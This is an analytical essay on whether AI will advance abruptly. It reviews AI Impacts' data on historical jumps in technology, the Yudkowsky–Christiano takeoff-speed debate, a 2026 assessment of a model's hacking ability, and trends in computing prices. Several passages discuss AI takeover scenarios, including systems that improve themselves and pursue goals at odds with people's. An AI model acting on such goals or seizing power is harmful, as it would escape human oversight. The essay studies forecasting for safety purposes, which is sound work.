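Nuclear weapons are the strongest case of a jump. Grace noted in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. The best explosive was 4,500 times as effective as TNT by 1945, and 5 million times as effective by 1960.

A rough calculation gives a figure close to the 7,000 years. Over about eleven centuries, the power of explosives per unit weight doubled twice, from half to twice that of TNT. Nuclear weapons raised it to 4,500 times TNT's, which is about eleven more doublings, or about 6,000 years of progress at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports around 7,000 years from fuller data. The staff also tried a linear trend, and an exponential one without the early figure for gunpowder, and still got more than 3,000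 years.

The first nuclear weapons were a huge advance in explosive power per weight, but possibly no advance in power per dollar. AI Impacts estimated the cost, in 2014 dollars, of producing the explosive power of a ton of TNT. TNT cost about $10,000 in 1920, and ammonium nitrate, another common explosive, about $5,600. Building one more bomb of the type that the United States dropped on Nagasaki cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project, which developed the bombs, over the nine made by the end of 1946 raises the figure to about $111,000. The comparison somewhat favors conventional explosives, since their prices leave out the casing and everything else in a weapon, but even allowing for this, there is no sign that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper for their power.

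Other famous inventions, including penicillin, did not produce a substantial jump on any measure that the staff tried. US deaths from syphilis fell steeply in the twentieth century, but the fastest drop came slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use, and no point was more than ten years ahead of the trend. Doctors already had a drug that worked, and penicillin's main advantage seems to have been that it was much less terrible to take. Particle accelerators and the capacity of telecommunications cables also improved smoothly.

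Two of the trends were about AI, and neither contained a ten-year discontinuity. One was the ImageNet competition, in which programs label pictures. Every team got at least 25% of the images wrong in 2010 and 2011, but AlexNet, a neural network, got only 16.4% wrong in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this three years ahead of the trend in the raw error rate. The staff thought it more realistic to use the logarithm or the reciprocal of the error rate, because going from 50% errors to 49% is easier than going from 2% to 1%. Those measures put AlexNet four and six years ahead.

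This result is weak evidence that AlexNet was an ordinary advance. The competition was only two years old, so there was little trend to compare AlexNet against. The raw error rate also left little room for a ten-year jump. If AlexNet's improvement of about nine points equalled four years of progress, eliminating the remaining 16 points would have equalled about seven more, so even a program that made no mistakes would have been only about ten years ahead.

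Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard hardware and gives them Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from game results. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the top rating from 1984 to 2018 and finds steady progress apart from one visible jump in 2008, equal to four years of progress at the previous rate. Part of the jump came from faster computers, which the testers began using at the same time as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the top rating.

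### Which measures jump

Nuclear weapons jumped on one measure but not on another, so some kinds of measure may be more prone to jumps. AI Impacts sorted the 38 trends by subject (a technical quantity, a product that people use, a whole industry or society at large) and by how close the measure comes to what people want. A *feature* is something good that isn't the main point, such as the size of a ship. A *performance* measure, such as cotton ginned per person per day, approximates the purpose of the activity. A *value* measure, such as the price of books, also accounts for costs.

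| Kind of measure | Trends | With any discontinuity | With a large one | Discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 13 | 11 | 4.6 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Simple features of products jumped far more often than measures of how well the products performed. None of the six performance trends had a large discontinuity. Jumps were even rarer in the last row of the table than the count suggests, because all five discontinuities come from a single trend, the number of books produced in Western Europe. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* has only one data point for each century before 1500 and one for each half-century afterwards. AI Impacts staff acknowledge that a jump of a hundred years in such data might be imperceptible from one year to the next.

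AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress is smooth on measures people care a lot about, because they search hard for improvements and usually find plenty of small ones. Armies care about power per weight, but they care more about cost-effectiveness. A single determined builder can also push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing everything else, as the makers of the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun did.

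The data are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. They include only six performance trends and three value trends. None of the value trends had a discontinuity, but their data were so poor that the staff could easily have missed one. Grace also pointed out that the pattern could come from the way people suggested cases. If outsiders are better at recognizing jumps in features, the dataset will contain unusually jumpy features even if features in general are not jumpy.

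### How the choice of curve decides the answer

The Royal Navy's largest warships are a good test of the method because the records run from 1637 to 1876 and the result changes completely with the choice of trend curve. AI Impacts measured the ships by tonnage, an old estimate of cargo capacity based on length and width, and by displacement, which is the ship's weight. Under the usual assumptions, with a linear trend followed by an exponential one, it found eleven discontinuities of between 10 and 77 years in tonnage and six in displacement, the largest of which was 59 years.

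The staff then tried a hyperbola, a curve that rises faster and faster until it reaches infinity on a particular date:

> tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here *c* and *d* are constants chosen to fit the data. On this curve, one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line, and when it reaches zero, in about 1869, the predicted ship is infinitely large. The curve fits surprisingly well. Starting from the 1,883 tons of the *Royal Sovereign* in 1701, it predicts about 2,580 tons for 1804 and 8,250 for 1867, and the record ships of those years measured 2,530 and 8,946 tons. Neither tonnage nor displacement has a discontinuity of more than ten years when measured against the hyperbola.

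Near the end, though, the hyperbola makes large discontinuities impossible. The curve predicts ships of any size by 1869, so no ship can be further ahead of schedule than the time left until then. The *Warrior* was nine years early in 1860, the maximum possible. The *Great Eastern* was clearly a large jump, with about six times the volume of any other ship afloat in 1858, but its lead in tonnage falls from 416 years to 11, again the maximum.

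Someone who had used the exponential curve to forecast tonnage would have been surprised eleven times, always in the same direction. This suggests that the curve was wrong, and AI Impacts staff think the growth of warships may have been closer to hyperbolic for a while. The choice of curve depends on what one expects of technology in general. AI Impacts uses linear and exponential curves by default because they are common, and it has no explanation for why warships would have grown hyperbolically.

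These two trends account for 17 of the 88 discontinuities, so nearly a fifth of the total depends on this one choice. On a smaller scale, the same is true of land speed records, which have no discontinuities of more than ten years when measured against one straight line through all the records, but four, of 12 to 25 years, when measured against several shorter lines. The staff treated ten trends as linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had discontinuities. The twenty trends that kept one shape were only about half as likely to have any. Some of the discontinuities may therefore reflect a poorly fitting curve, which is a good reason to rely mainly on the robust ones.

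### Sempere's check

Nuño Sempere took the question from AI Impacts' list of suggested projects and collected separate data on two cases. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* measures ships by length. The *Great Eastern* was 211 meters long, a little less than twice as long as earlier ships, and no ship was longer until the *Oceanic* in 1899. Sempere therefore calls it a discontinuity of about 40 years. AI Impacts learned of this work only after finishing its own.

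AI Impacts' figure of 400 years and Sempere's figure of 40 are compatible. AI Impacts estimated how long ships would have taken to reach the *Great Eastern*'s size at their old rate of growth, while Sempere counted how long they actually took, which was much less because growth sped up. Sempere's number might be more useful for planning, but it is only available decades after the event. The check also doesn't solve the selection problem. Someone in a Facebook group had suggested the ship to Sempere because it was surprising, and Sempere cautioned against drawing a base rate from it.

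The second case is the time needed to travel around the world. Sempere found four jumps and calculated each one twice, first assuming that travelers save a constant number of days each year, then assuming that the time falls by a constant percentage:

| Year | Change | Constant number of days | Constant percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | first two explorers to later followers | 203 years | 240 years |
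| 1870 | expeditions to liners and trains | 740 years | 1,986 years |
| 1931 | ships to aircraft | 11 years | 40.5 years |
| 1961 | aircraft to Yuri Gagarin's spacecraft | 1 year | 27.5 years |

The early data are poor, and Sempere was most confident about 1931. The most striking row is Gagarin's flight, which cut the record time to about one-eighteenth of the previous one, yet was almost exactly on schedule under the first assumption. That assumption can't hold for long, since it soon predicts negative travel times. But the two columns show, as the warships did, that whether a point counts as a discontinuity depends on the model used to extend the past, and Sempere drew the same conclusion.

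### Errors in the record

The staff warn that the collection probably contains many minor errors, judging by how many they have already corrected and how unreliable some of the sources are. One error is the date of the printing press's invention, which is given as 1492 on the main page, in its copy on the AI Impacts wiki, and in the summary of the page on book production. The body of the book production page correctly places Gutenberg's work around 1439. The error doesn't affect the calculation, because both dates fall before the data point for 1500.

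The number of trends varies too. Grace's blog post gives 37 at the start and 38 at the end, and the main page gives 38. The post's comparison of product features with everything else adds up to 38, but its breakdown by curve shape adds up to 37. Most likely, the staff added one trend late and did not update every count, so 38 is the better figure.

The AI Impacts post is least reliable on HMS *Warrior*, which it lists among the robust moderate discontinuities but later calls non-robust. The post also describes the *Warrior* as an earlier ship than the *Great Eastern* and credits its design to Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the *Great Eastern*'s engineer. According to the page on ship size, the *Warrior* dates from 1860, two years after the *Great Eastern*, and some people associate its design with Brunel's partner, John Scott Russell. That page's text mentions ten discontinuities in tonnage, but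 the table below it lists eleven, possibly because one of them is a jump of exactly ten years.

Grace expected errors like these and deliberately limited the time she spent looking for them, because the question was about very large effects. She would not have been surprised if further checking changed the list of ten by one or two events, but would have been if it added or removed more than three. None of the errors above changes which events are on the list, though the choice of curve could, since the *Great Eastern* would no longer qualify on the hyperbolic trend.

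## What the historical jumps say about how abruptly AI will advance

AI Impacts studied historical jumps in technologies such as bridges and cotton gins because people disagree about how abruptly AI will advance. If a single advance puts one AI system far ahead of all earlier ones, the system's owners might be able to overpower everyone else, and most of the danger might come on the day they switch it on. Preparing for that day makes sense only if such a leap is reasonably likely.

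In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page from early 2018, AI Impacts first estimates how likely a large jump would be if AI were like any other technology, and puts the chance very low. It then considers eleven reasons to think AI is different and finds none convincing, though it acknowledges that many thinkers disagree and calls the question open.

When the staff wrote the page, they had verified about five jumps of more than ten years. Two years later they had 88, and nearly a third of the trends they had studied contained a jump that was both large and robust. The page's starting estimate of "extremely low" is still fair for the chance that any particular advance will be such a jump, since only 1.4% of new data points were, but it is too strong for the chance that a technology will jump at some point in its history. The 1.4% figure is more relevant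 to whether AI will jump at the moment it reaches human level, and the figure of nearly a third is more relevant to whether it will jump at any stage.

The estimate also leaves out first appearances. For example, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate of zero. AI Impacts excluded such cases because every measure starts with a jump like this.

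### What evolution did with apes

Humans are vastly more successful than other apes, though their lineages split recently by evolutionary standards. If small changes to an ape's brain made that much difference, small changes to an AI system might too. AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for surviving and getting along socially in the short term, rather than for the things humans are good at, and by that standard humans may not be so far ahead of earlier hominids. Developers who aim directly at human-like abilities should come across weaker versions first. It is also unclear how much of human success comes from better individual brains and how much from language, which lets people share what they discover.

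A related argument is that humans differ from other apes mainly in brain size, so adding hardware to an AI system might bring outsized gains. The staff answer that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve performance, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI neared human level. This is a good reply, and companies have since acted much as it predicts, spending more on hardware as soon as they saw that it helped.

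AI Impacts' reply about evolution's aims is only half successful. In his first reaction, in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he did not see how it answered the point about how quickly hominids improved. He later argued that brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting neighbors turned out to be able to build nuclear plants, so some small change in the design of a mind has very wide effects. That remains true whatever evolution was selecting for. But the reply does show that AI developers need not come across the change the way evolution did, with nothing useful just before it.

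### Feedback loops and missing insights

AI could also help to improve AI. Each improvement would make the next one easier, and progress might accelerate until it looked like a jump, even though no step was much bigger than the one before. AI Impacts argues that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate the world, so anyone who expects this one to do so needs a special reason.

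This is the weakest of the replies. The outcome depends on how strong this particular loop is, and a survey of other loops doesn't help much in estimating that. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the number shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 times it grows by about the same factor. The staff did say they would reconsider if quantitative models of AI research implied very fast growth.

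Intelligence may also depend on one simple idea that nobody has had yet, and whoever found it would make decades of progress at once. Some people find this plausible because evolution arrived at intelligence fairly quickly, or because they suspect that the thinking needed to play the board game Go is most of what a mind needs for anything else. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps have still been rare. This argument is weaker because nobody at AI Impacts had checked whether simple inventions produce jumps more often than complicated ones. The staff list evidence that simple inventions do so among the things that would change their minds.

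### Copies, thresholds and board games

Once developers have built one advanced system, they can run many copies of it. They will probably have plenty of hardware for this, because searching for a good design takes more computing power than training one system, and training takes more than running it. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each of them it replaces a slightly worse audio player. Copying can amplify a jump but not create one, so the reply works if the previous AI system was also only slightly worse.

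Thresholds are harder to dismiss. Boats can improve gradually until they suddenly can reach the next island, and AI might improve gradually until it suddenly becomes very valuable or very dangerous. The staff answer that performance can jump at a threshold without a jump in value for money. If guns were a hundred times more useful when they fired at just over 500 meters a second than at just under, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price.

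That would explain why nuclear weapons jumped in explosive power per weight but not obviously in explosive power per dollar. This explanation is less reassuring about AI, because someone who fears that a system could take over the world cares about what it can do, regardless of what it cost to build. AI Impacts' later histories also include clear threshold cases, such as the first airplane with the range to cross the Atlantic.

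One threshold that might matter for AI is the point at which machines become slightly better than people. AI Impacts replies that people differ in ability and work consists of many tasks, so machines will overtake people at different times in different places. That seems right for the economy as a whole.

Uneven skills could still cause a jump. A machine can't replace a driver until it is adequate at every part of driving, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when self-driving cars become common. The staff reply that this ought to happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, and that people usually adopt the parts of a machine that already work, as drivers did with computer navigation. But they concede that some advantages don't transfer. If a computer is fast but drives badly, a human driver can't make use of its speed.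 For advantages like that, the staff's only remaining argument against a jump is that jumps are rare in general.

AI might also start high on some measure that nobody tracks yet. Airplane width, for example, started at 40 feet rather than growing gradually from zero. AI Impacts thinks this rarely happens on measures that matter, because anything that could transform the economy would also cause a jump in something people already measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This argument helps in recognizing an important jump, but the reason not to expect one is still the low base rate of jumps in the past.

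The remaining reason is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself several board games. Some people had told the staff it was a discontinuity, but the staff hadn't investigated. They wrote that if AI had recently made a substantial jump on a measure people had worked hard to improve, they would expect more jumps.

In 2021, Christiano roughly estimated how far DeepMind had jumped ahead of the trend in Go. Programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and he put DeepMind's best program about 3,200 points above the best one from 2012. That is sixteen years of progress in about five, or eleven years ahead of trend. After allowing for faster hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years, AI Impacts' minimum for a discontinuity. He did not take this as a sign of future jumps, because hardly anyone had invested in Go programs before DeepMind put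 a large team on the problem.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

MIRI's researchers disagreed with AI Impacts from the start but took years to reply at length. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, objected to the word "discontinuity". He said that different people would build AI in different ways, and he expected some new system to start on a much steeper learning curve than existing ones and pass all of human knowledge in an afternoon. He did not think the main question was whether a single system would leap ahead as it learned. Grace answered that by "discontinuity" she had always meant a new system doing much better than the previous one. They therefore agreed about what would count as a jump but disagreed about how likely one was.

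In 2019, a LessWrong reader posted a question titled *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*. Someone replied on MIRI's behalf that its researchers had not properly responded, but that this did not mean they agreed. They had been busy, and their views had "a lot of pieces to articulate". Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff speeds in September 2021, in long text conversations that several other researchers joined.

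Christiano expects AI to transform the world, but he thinks competition will make its progress smooth. Improving a technology usually takes a lot of work, and when the rewards are large, many people do that work and find the easy improvements early. That leaves the leading developers no easy way to leap ahead. By the time AI is powerful enough to take over the world, he expects the industry to be investing trillions of dollars. Anyone who could raise the money for such a system could have raised half as much six months earlier, built a weaker one and made enormous profits in the meantime. He expects an AI that takes a month to improve itself beyond recognition to transform the world years before one that could do it in a day arrives.

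Yudkowsky thinks this description doesn't match the real world. "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly," he wrote, and he argued that nobody in 1903 could have predicted it from trends in travel. He denies that a system with 95% of the necessary technology will have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. As examples, he says that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that chimpanzees have nearly all of the machinery in a human brain but have not made even a tenth of humans' progress toward reaching the moon.

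He also doubts that companies invest in every promising approach. They were spending billions on software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, its first champion-level Go program, but no comparable team was trying to build anything like it. His most direct answer to Christiano is that an industry can be rich and competitive while only one group pursues the crucial approach.

The two sides drew opposite lessons from the Wright brothers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who took part in the conversations, explained Christiano's view that new things do appear suddenly, but as poor prototypes that hardly matter. Airplanes changed travel only after decades of investment. On this view, systems such as AlexNet were AI's equivalent of the first flight, and AI is now in the long period of improvement that follows.

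### What bridges have to do with it

Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked why anyone in this argument cared about ships and bridges. A program that could match human scientists without much computing power may or may not be within reach. He considered that a question about computer science, and saw no reason why a world with such a program should also have more sudden changes in bridge length. Yudkowsky agreed, and compared the exercise to studying how high various species fly near the dawn of the hominids to calculate whether one of them will ever leave the atmosphere.

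Cotra replied that the histories are relevant because people try hard to improve both bridges and AI. The question is how often such efforts produce a trick that beats everything before it by a wide margin. Carl Shulman, another researcher who shared much of Christiano's view, said that useful ideas had turned out not to be very lumpy, in computer science as elsewhere. He expected AI to speed up its own development dramatically, but said that a huge leap in software at exactly the same time would be a "separate, additional miracle".

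Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the data only as a starting point. He began with a chance of about 5% and was willing to move a long way from it if he learned something that set AI apart, but he hadn't seen anything that did. Bensinger thought the starting point was irrelevant because the technology was general intelligence, which had already taken over the world once. He compared this to standing in a bookstore, where there is no reason to worry that most stores don't sell books. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, didn't see how he could give Bensinger's scenario more than 5% without giving as much to countless startups with plausible stories about revolutionizing their industries.

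Shah's approach is the most defensible. A 5% chance of a jump means odds of 19 to 1 against, so raising it to 50% takes evidence that is 19 times as probable if AI will jump as if it won't. The rise of humans is the only evidence in the conversations that might be that strong, and the two sides disagree most about how to interpret it.

Christiano repeatedly asked for an example, other than nuclear weapons, of a technology whose impact was as sudden as the one Yudkowsky expected from AI. AI Impacts' list of ten large, robust jumps gives Yudkowsky little support, since several of those technologies had little practical use. Yudkowsky answered that someone determined to see smooth progress in industries could surely draw a graph that made even nuclear weapons look like ordinary progress. He meant this as a criticism, but AI Impacts had already done something similar by comparing costs.

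They also struggled to find anything to bet on, because both expected most trends to continue in the near future. One of the few clear differences concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Christiano thought AI was well over five years from a gold medal, while Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance by the end of 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. That counts in Yudkowsky's favor, though it is better evidence that AI advances quickly than that it advances in jumps. Christiano had expected large gains once companies spent more on the problem, but not large enough for a gold medal by then.

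### Sempere's fifty technologies

Shah's 5% was a round number, and AI Impacts' data can't supply a better one, because people suggested the trends for looking abrupt. Sempere had already tried to avoid this bias by taking fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. The list included candle making, condoms, radar and roller coasters. Sempere read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that progress had been discontinuous at some point for 19, might have been for 13 and probably hadn't been for 18. Twelve of the fifty, or 24%, seemed to have had a big discontinuity.

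These are quick judgments by one person who finds discontinuities interesting, and Sempere warned that this probably produced some false positives. AI Impacts used stricter standards, and Sempere guessed that a third of the twelve would meet them as large and robust discontinuities, which leaves four out of fifty, or 8%. Technologies with a big jump took 88 years on average to reach it, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginnings, whichever was later. That suggests a yearly chance of about 1% for a technology that will jump at some point.

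AI Impacts replied that the two projects had measured different parts of one process. Its own investigation had first filtered technologies twice. Someone had to suggest that a technology might have jumped, and brief research had to show that it was worth a closer look. Its 32% is the share of trends with a large robust jump among those that passed both filters. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that would pass them. The results can therefore be combined. Eight of Sempere's fifty technologies were also in AI Impacts' investigation. Sempere had classed seven of them as big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three of the eight. Three-sevenths of 24% is about 10%, and 32% of 24% is about 8%. Both are close to Sempere's guess, although three cases out of seven is a very small sample.

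Another difficulty raised in the reply is that some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover dozens of technologies, so they are likely to contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. AI may also be best thought of as a broad field, but then many of its possible jumps would be harmless. A jump in diagnosing cancer, for example, would be much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics. Sempere compared broad and narrow categories and found big discontinuities in 24% of each.

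For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large robust jump to about 30%, partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, looked like it might be one. Sempere admitted having no principled method for the adjustment, and readers objected that GPT-3 had followed a known relation between model size and performance. When Sempere cited the 24% in the 2021 debate as a reason to think 5% was too low, Shah answered that the two were compatible, since 24% is the chance of a jump at any point in a field's history and 5% is the chance of one just as AI reaches human level.

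### Abrupt and fast

Much of this dispute is easier to follow if one distinguishes abrupt progress from fast progress. An advance is abrupt if it lands far above the earlier trend, and progress is fast if the trend is steep. The *Great Eastern* was an abrupt advance in shipbuilding, where progress was not fast. Covid-19 cases rose fast but not abruptly in early 2020, following a fairly smooth curve, and governments were closing schools within weeks.

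Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards. In his definition, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, and the world economy was growing by 3% or 4% a year when he and Yudkowsky talked. He also described how AI might make AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again after six months, and again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would happen within a year, but none would be a sharp break from the one before.

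In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year, so a system that scored 50 one year would score 150 the next. The increase would look normal on a plot of the scores, even though AI would have gone from useless to brilliant in twelve months.

Smooth progress has advantages for safety. People see weaker versions of a problem before the dangerous one, and they can use less capable systems to check slightly more capable ones. How much this helps depends on whether people have time to react and whether they do. Yudkowsky, who had just watched governments respond to Covid, doubted that they would. Christiano was more hopeful, but he thought the basic danger, building powerful systems whose goals conflict with people's, had almost nothing to do with the speed of takeoff.

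A smooth trend can also leave one group far ahead of another. Kokotajlo, who worked on AI Impacts' histories, described a scenario in which the leading AI project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI has sped up research enough by then, that lead could equal one of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. A commenter on Sempere's work asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs, who encountered the results of centuries of European improvements all at once.

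### Seven months ahead of trend

Computer security provides a recent test of the method. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of trend, but it was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

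Seven months ahead of trend is far short of a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, which requires at least ten years. Even AlexNet was only three to six years ahead. The result counts against the view that Mythos had left the old trend far behind. But it covers one skill in one model, which people examined because it had alarmed them, so it can't show how often AI jumps. It also doesn't test Yudkowsky's main prediction, which is about systems that can improve themselves without human help.

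The ten-year minimum may be a poor fit for AI. If some ability doubled every six months, a hypothetical rate, a system ten years ahead of trend would be about a million times better than expected, while a system seven months ahead would be a little more than twice as good. Hardly any advance could pass AI Impacts' test in a field moving that fast, yet Anthropic held back a model because of an advance far too small to pass it.

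## Tracking the price of computing and comparing it with the brain

Computing has been getting cheaper for about three-quarters of a century, steadily enough that people have long used its price to forecast AI. Grace (2015) explained the reasoning in an April blog post. If the brain is something like a very good computer, large projects will eventually be able to afford as much computation as a brain performs. A team with that much hardware might need only a modest software effort to build human-level AI if the brain's methods are simple, but no affordable amount of hardware would be enough if the brain relies on undiscovered algorithms. Grace thought most possibilities lay between these extremes, which makes human-level AI unusually likely, though far from certain, to arrive around the time hardware matches the brain.

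Estimating when computing that matches a brain will be affordable requires four numbers: the price of computing, how fast that price is falling, how much computing it takes to match a brain, and how much somebody would pay for it. AI Impacts usually used $100 an hour for the last number, roughly the cost of a well-paid person.

### How to build a price trend

Older studies measured computing in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, while newer ones mostly use FLOPS. FLOPS figures also depend on the type of arithmetic. Single-precision arithmetic uses 32 bits for each number and half-precision uses 16, which is less exact but adequate for much of AI. Some chips have special circuits for the fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step, because neural networks do this constantly. Most published figures are theoretical peaks that manufacturers calculate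 from a chip's specifications, and actual performance is lower.

Hardware has a release price, which the manufacturer recommends at launch, and an active price, which sellers charge later. The Radeon HD 5850, a graphics chip, came out at $259 and cost $184.90 by March 2011. Active prices are closer to what people pay, but they include brief bargains on one or two units, which make no difference to a large AI project.

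After adjusting for inflation, a researcher keeps only the best value available at each date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the price. The slope gives a constant percentage fall per year. AI Impacts usually expressed this rate as the number of years computing takes to become ten times cheaper.

### Three answers in five years

AI Impacts first estimated, in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), that the computing power a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century. The paper compares four earlier efforts to measure the trend. Over the whole period since the 1940s, it finds slower growth, with MIPS per dollar rising tenfold about every five years and FLOPS per dollar every 7.7 years.

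The agreement among the four efforts is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of them relied largely on the same data, collected by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Another was a Wikipedia table, the only one of the four to supply a recent growth rate for FLOPS. The staff called this table dubious. Its 2015 price was less than a tenth of any they had found themselves, and they spent half an hour trying to confirm it without success. The four-year rate for FLOPS therefore depends on this table and on the fact that MIPS per dollar had grown about as fast.

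By late 2017 progress looked much slower. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* needed more accurate data, because an error of a factor of ten that hardly matters in a seventy-year trend would ruin a five-year one. It concentrated on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for graphics and now widely used for AI, because they were the cheapest source of FLOPS. Peak performance and launch prices suggested a tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years.

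As a check, the staff recovered old versions of a list of the best-value GPUs published by Passmark, a website that tests chips with its own benchmark. They suspected that the cheapest entries were errors, so they followed the 95th percentile of the top fifty. Its performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, a tenfold increase in about 12 years. Neither dataset showed any slowing between 2011 and 2017, so if progress had slowed, it had done so before the data began. However, Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took new types of chips and cloud computing into account and found that the fall in costs had slowed since the mid-2010s, but not earlier.

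The staff also said that they had looked for mistakes by searching for an error whenever a calculation gave an unbelievable result. This method would have missed errors that gave believable results, and they knew of no good remedy. Grace (2017) noted on the blog that progress seemed slower than before, yet the new prices were often far lower than the old trend predicted. She suspected that they had converted badly between different measures, or hadn't caught all the errors in "this cursed investigation".

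The next attempt, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), had much better price data. Bergal collected 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs from Passmark, covering 2011 to early 2020. She dropped the cheapest 5% of prices in each ten-day period (thirty-day for half precision) and fitted a curve to the lowest remaining prices. Single-precision computing was becoming ten times cheaper every 17 years, half-precision every 10 years, and half-precision fused multiply-adds about every 5. The faster rates may partly reflect manufacturers giving more of each chip to the newer kinds of arithmetic, and they can't keep increasing that share forever.

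For single precision, release prices gave 12.5 years instead of 17, and different starting dates explained only about one year of the gap. Bergal preferred active prices because they include discounts on older chips. In a Facebook group, she also offered $20 to anyone who could find a GPU with a release price below three cents per billion single-precision FLOPS, and nobody claimed it in two months.

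GPU prices rose in 2017, probably because people were buying GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Bergal repeated the analysis without the later years and concluded that the rise hadn't distorted the trends. For half precision, she reported that prices had fallen by 14% a year before the rise, or by a factor of ten in about 8 years. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because a tenfold fall at 14% a year would take about 15 years. Both figures are based on only two years of data.

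### How far the rates diverge

Epoch AI later examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Its paper *Trends in GPU price performance* found that FLOPS per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, considerably faster than most earlier work had found. For the GPUs typically used in AI research, the doubling time was 2.07 years.

Epoch AI's current series divides the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the total spent on them, whereas AI Impacts looked for the cheapest chip on the market. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't raise a chip's score. On this measure, performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell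 chips. The data cover only three years and one such change, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

If a tenfold improvement takes n years, the doubling time is 0.301n years, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. Growth over twenty years is a factor of 10^(20/n).

| Trend in computing per dollar | Tenfold in | Doubles in | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, about 1990–2015 | 4 years | 1.2 years | 100,000 times |
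| AI Impacts, FLOPS since the 1940s | 7.7 years | 2.3 years | 400 times |
| AI Impacts, 2011–2017 | 10–16 years | 3.0–4.8 years | 18–100 times |
| AI Impacts, single precision, 2011–2020 | 17 years | 5.1 years | 15 times |
| AI Impacts, half precision, 2015–2020 | 10 years | 3.0 years | 100 times |
| AI Impacts, fused multiply-add, 2015–2020 | 5 years | 1.5 years | 10,000 times |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | 8.2 years | 2.5 years | 280 times |
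| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 5.8 years | 1.7 years | 2,900 times |

AI Impacts published the four-year and 17-year rates only five years apart, but over twenty years the prices they project differ by a factor of more than 6,000. An AI system that needed computing to become a thousand times cheaper would become affordable in 12 years at the first rate and 51 years at the second. The project's rates for different kinds of arithmetic differ almost as much, so a forecaster has to know which kind an AI system will use before choosing a trend.

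### Counting signals in the brain

Estimates of how much computing the brain does vary even more than price trends. In her April post, Grace calculated what hardware equal to a brain would cost at 2015 prices under several of them. It came to $3 an hour using Moravec's estimate and $1,000 using Ray Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 calculations a second. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had estimated the computing needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail, and their three most plausible levels came to $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS, some of which the staff did not find credible.

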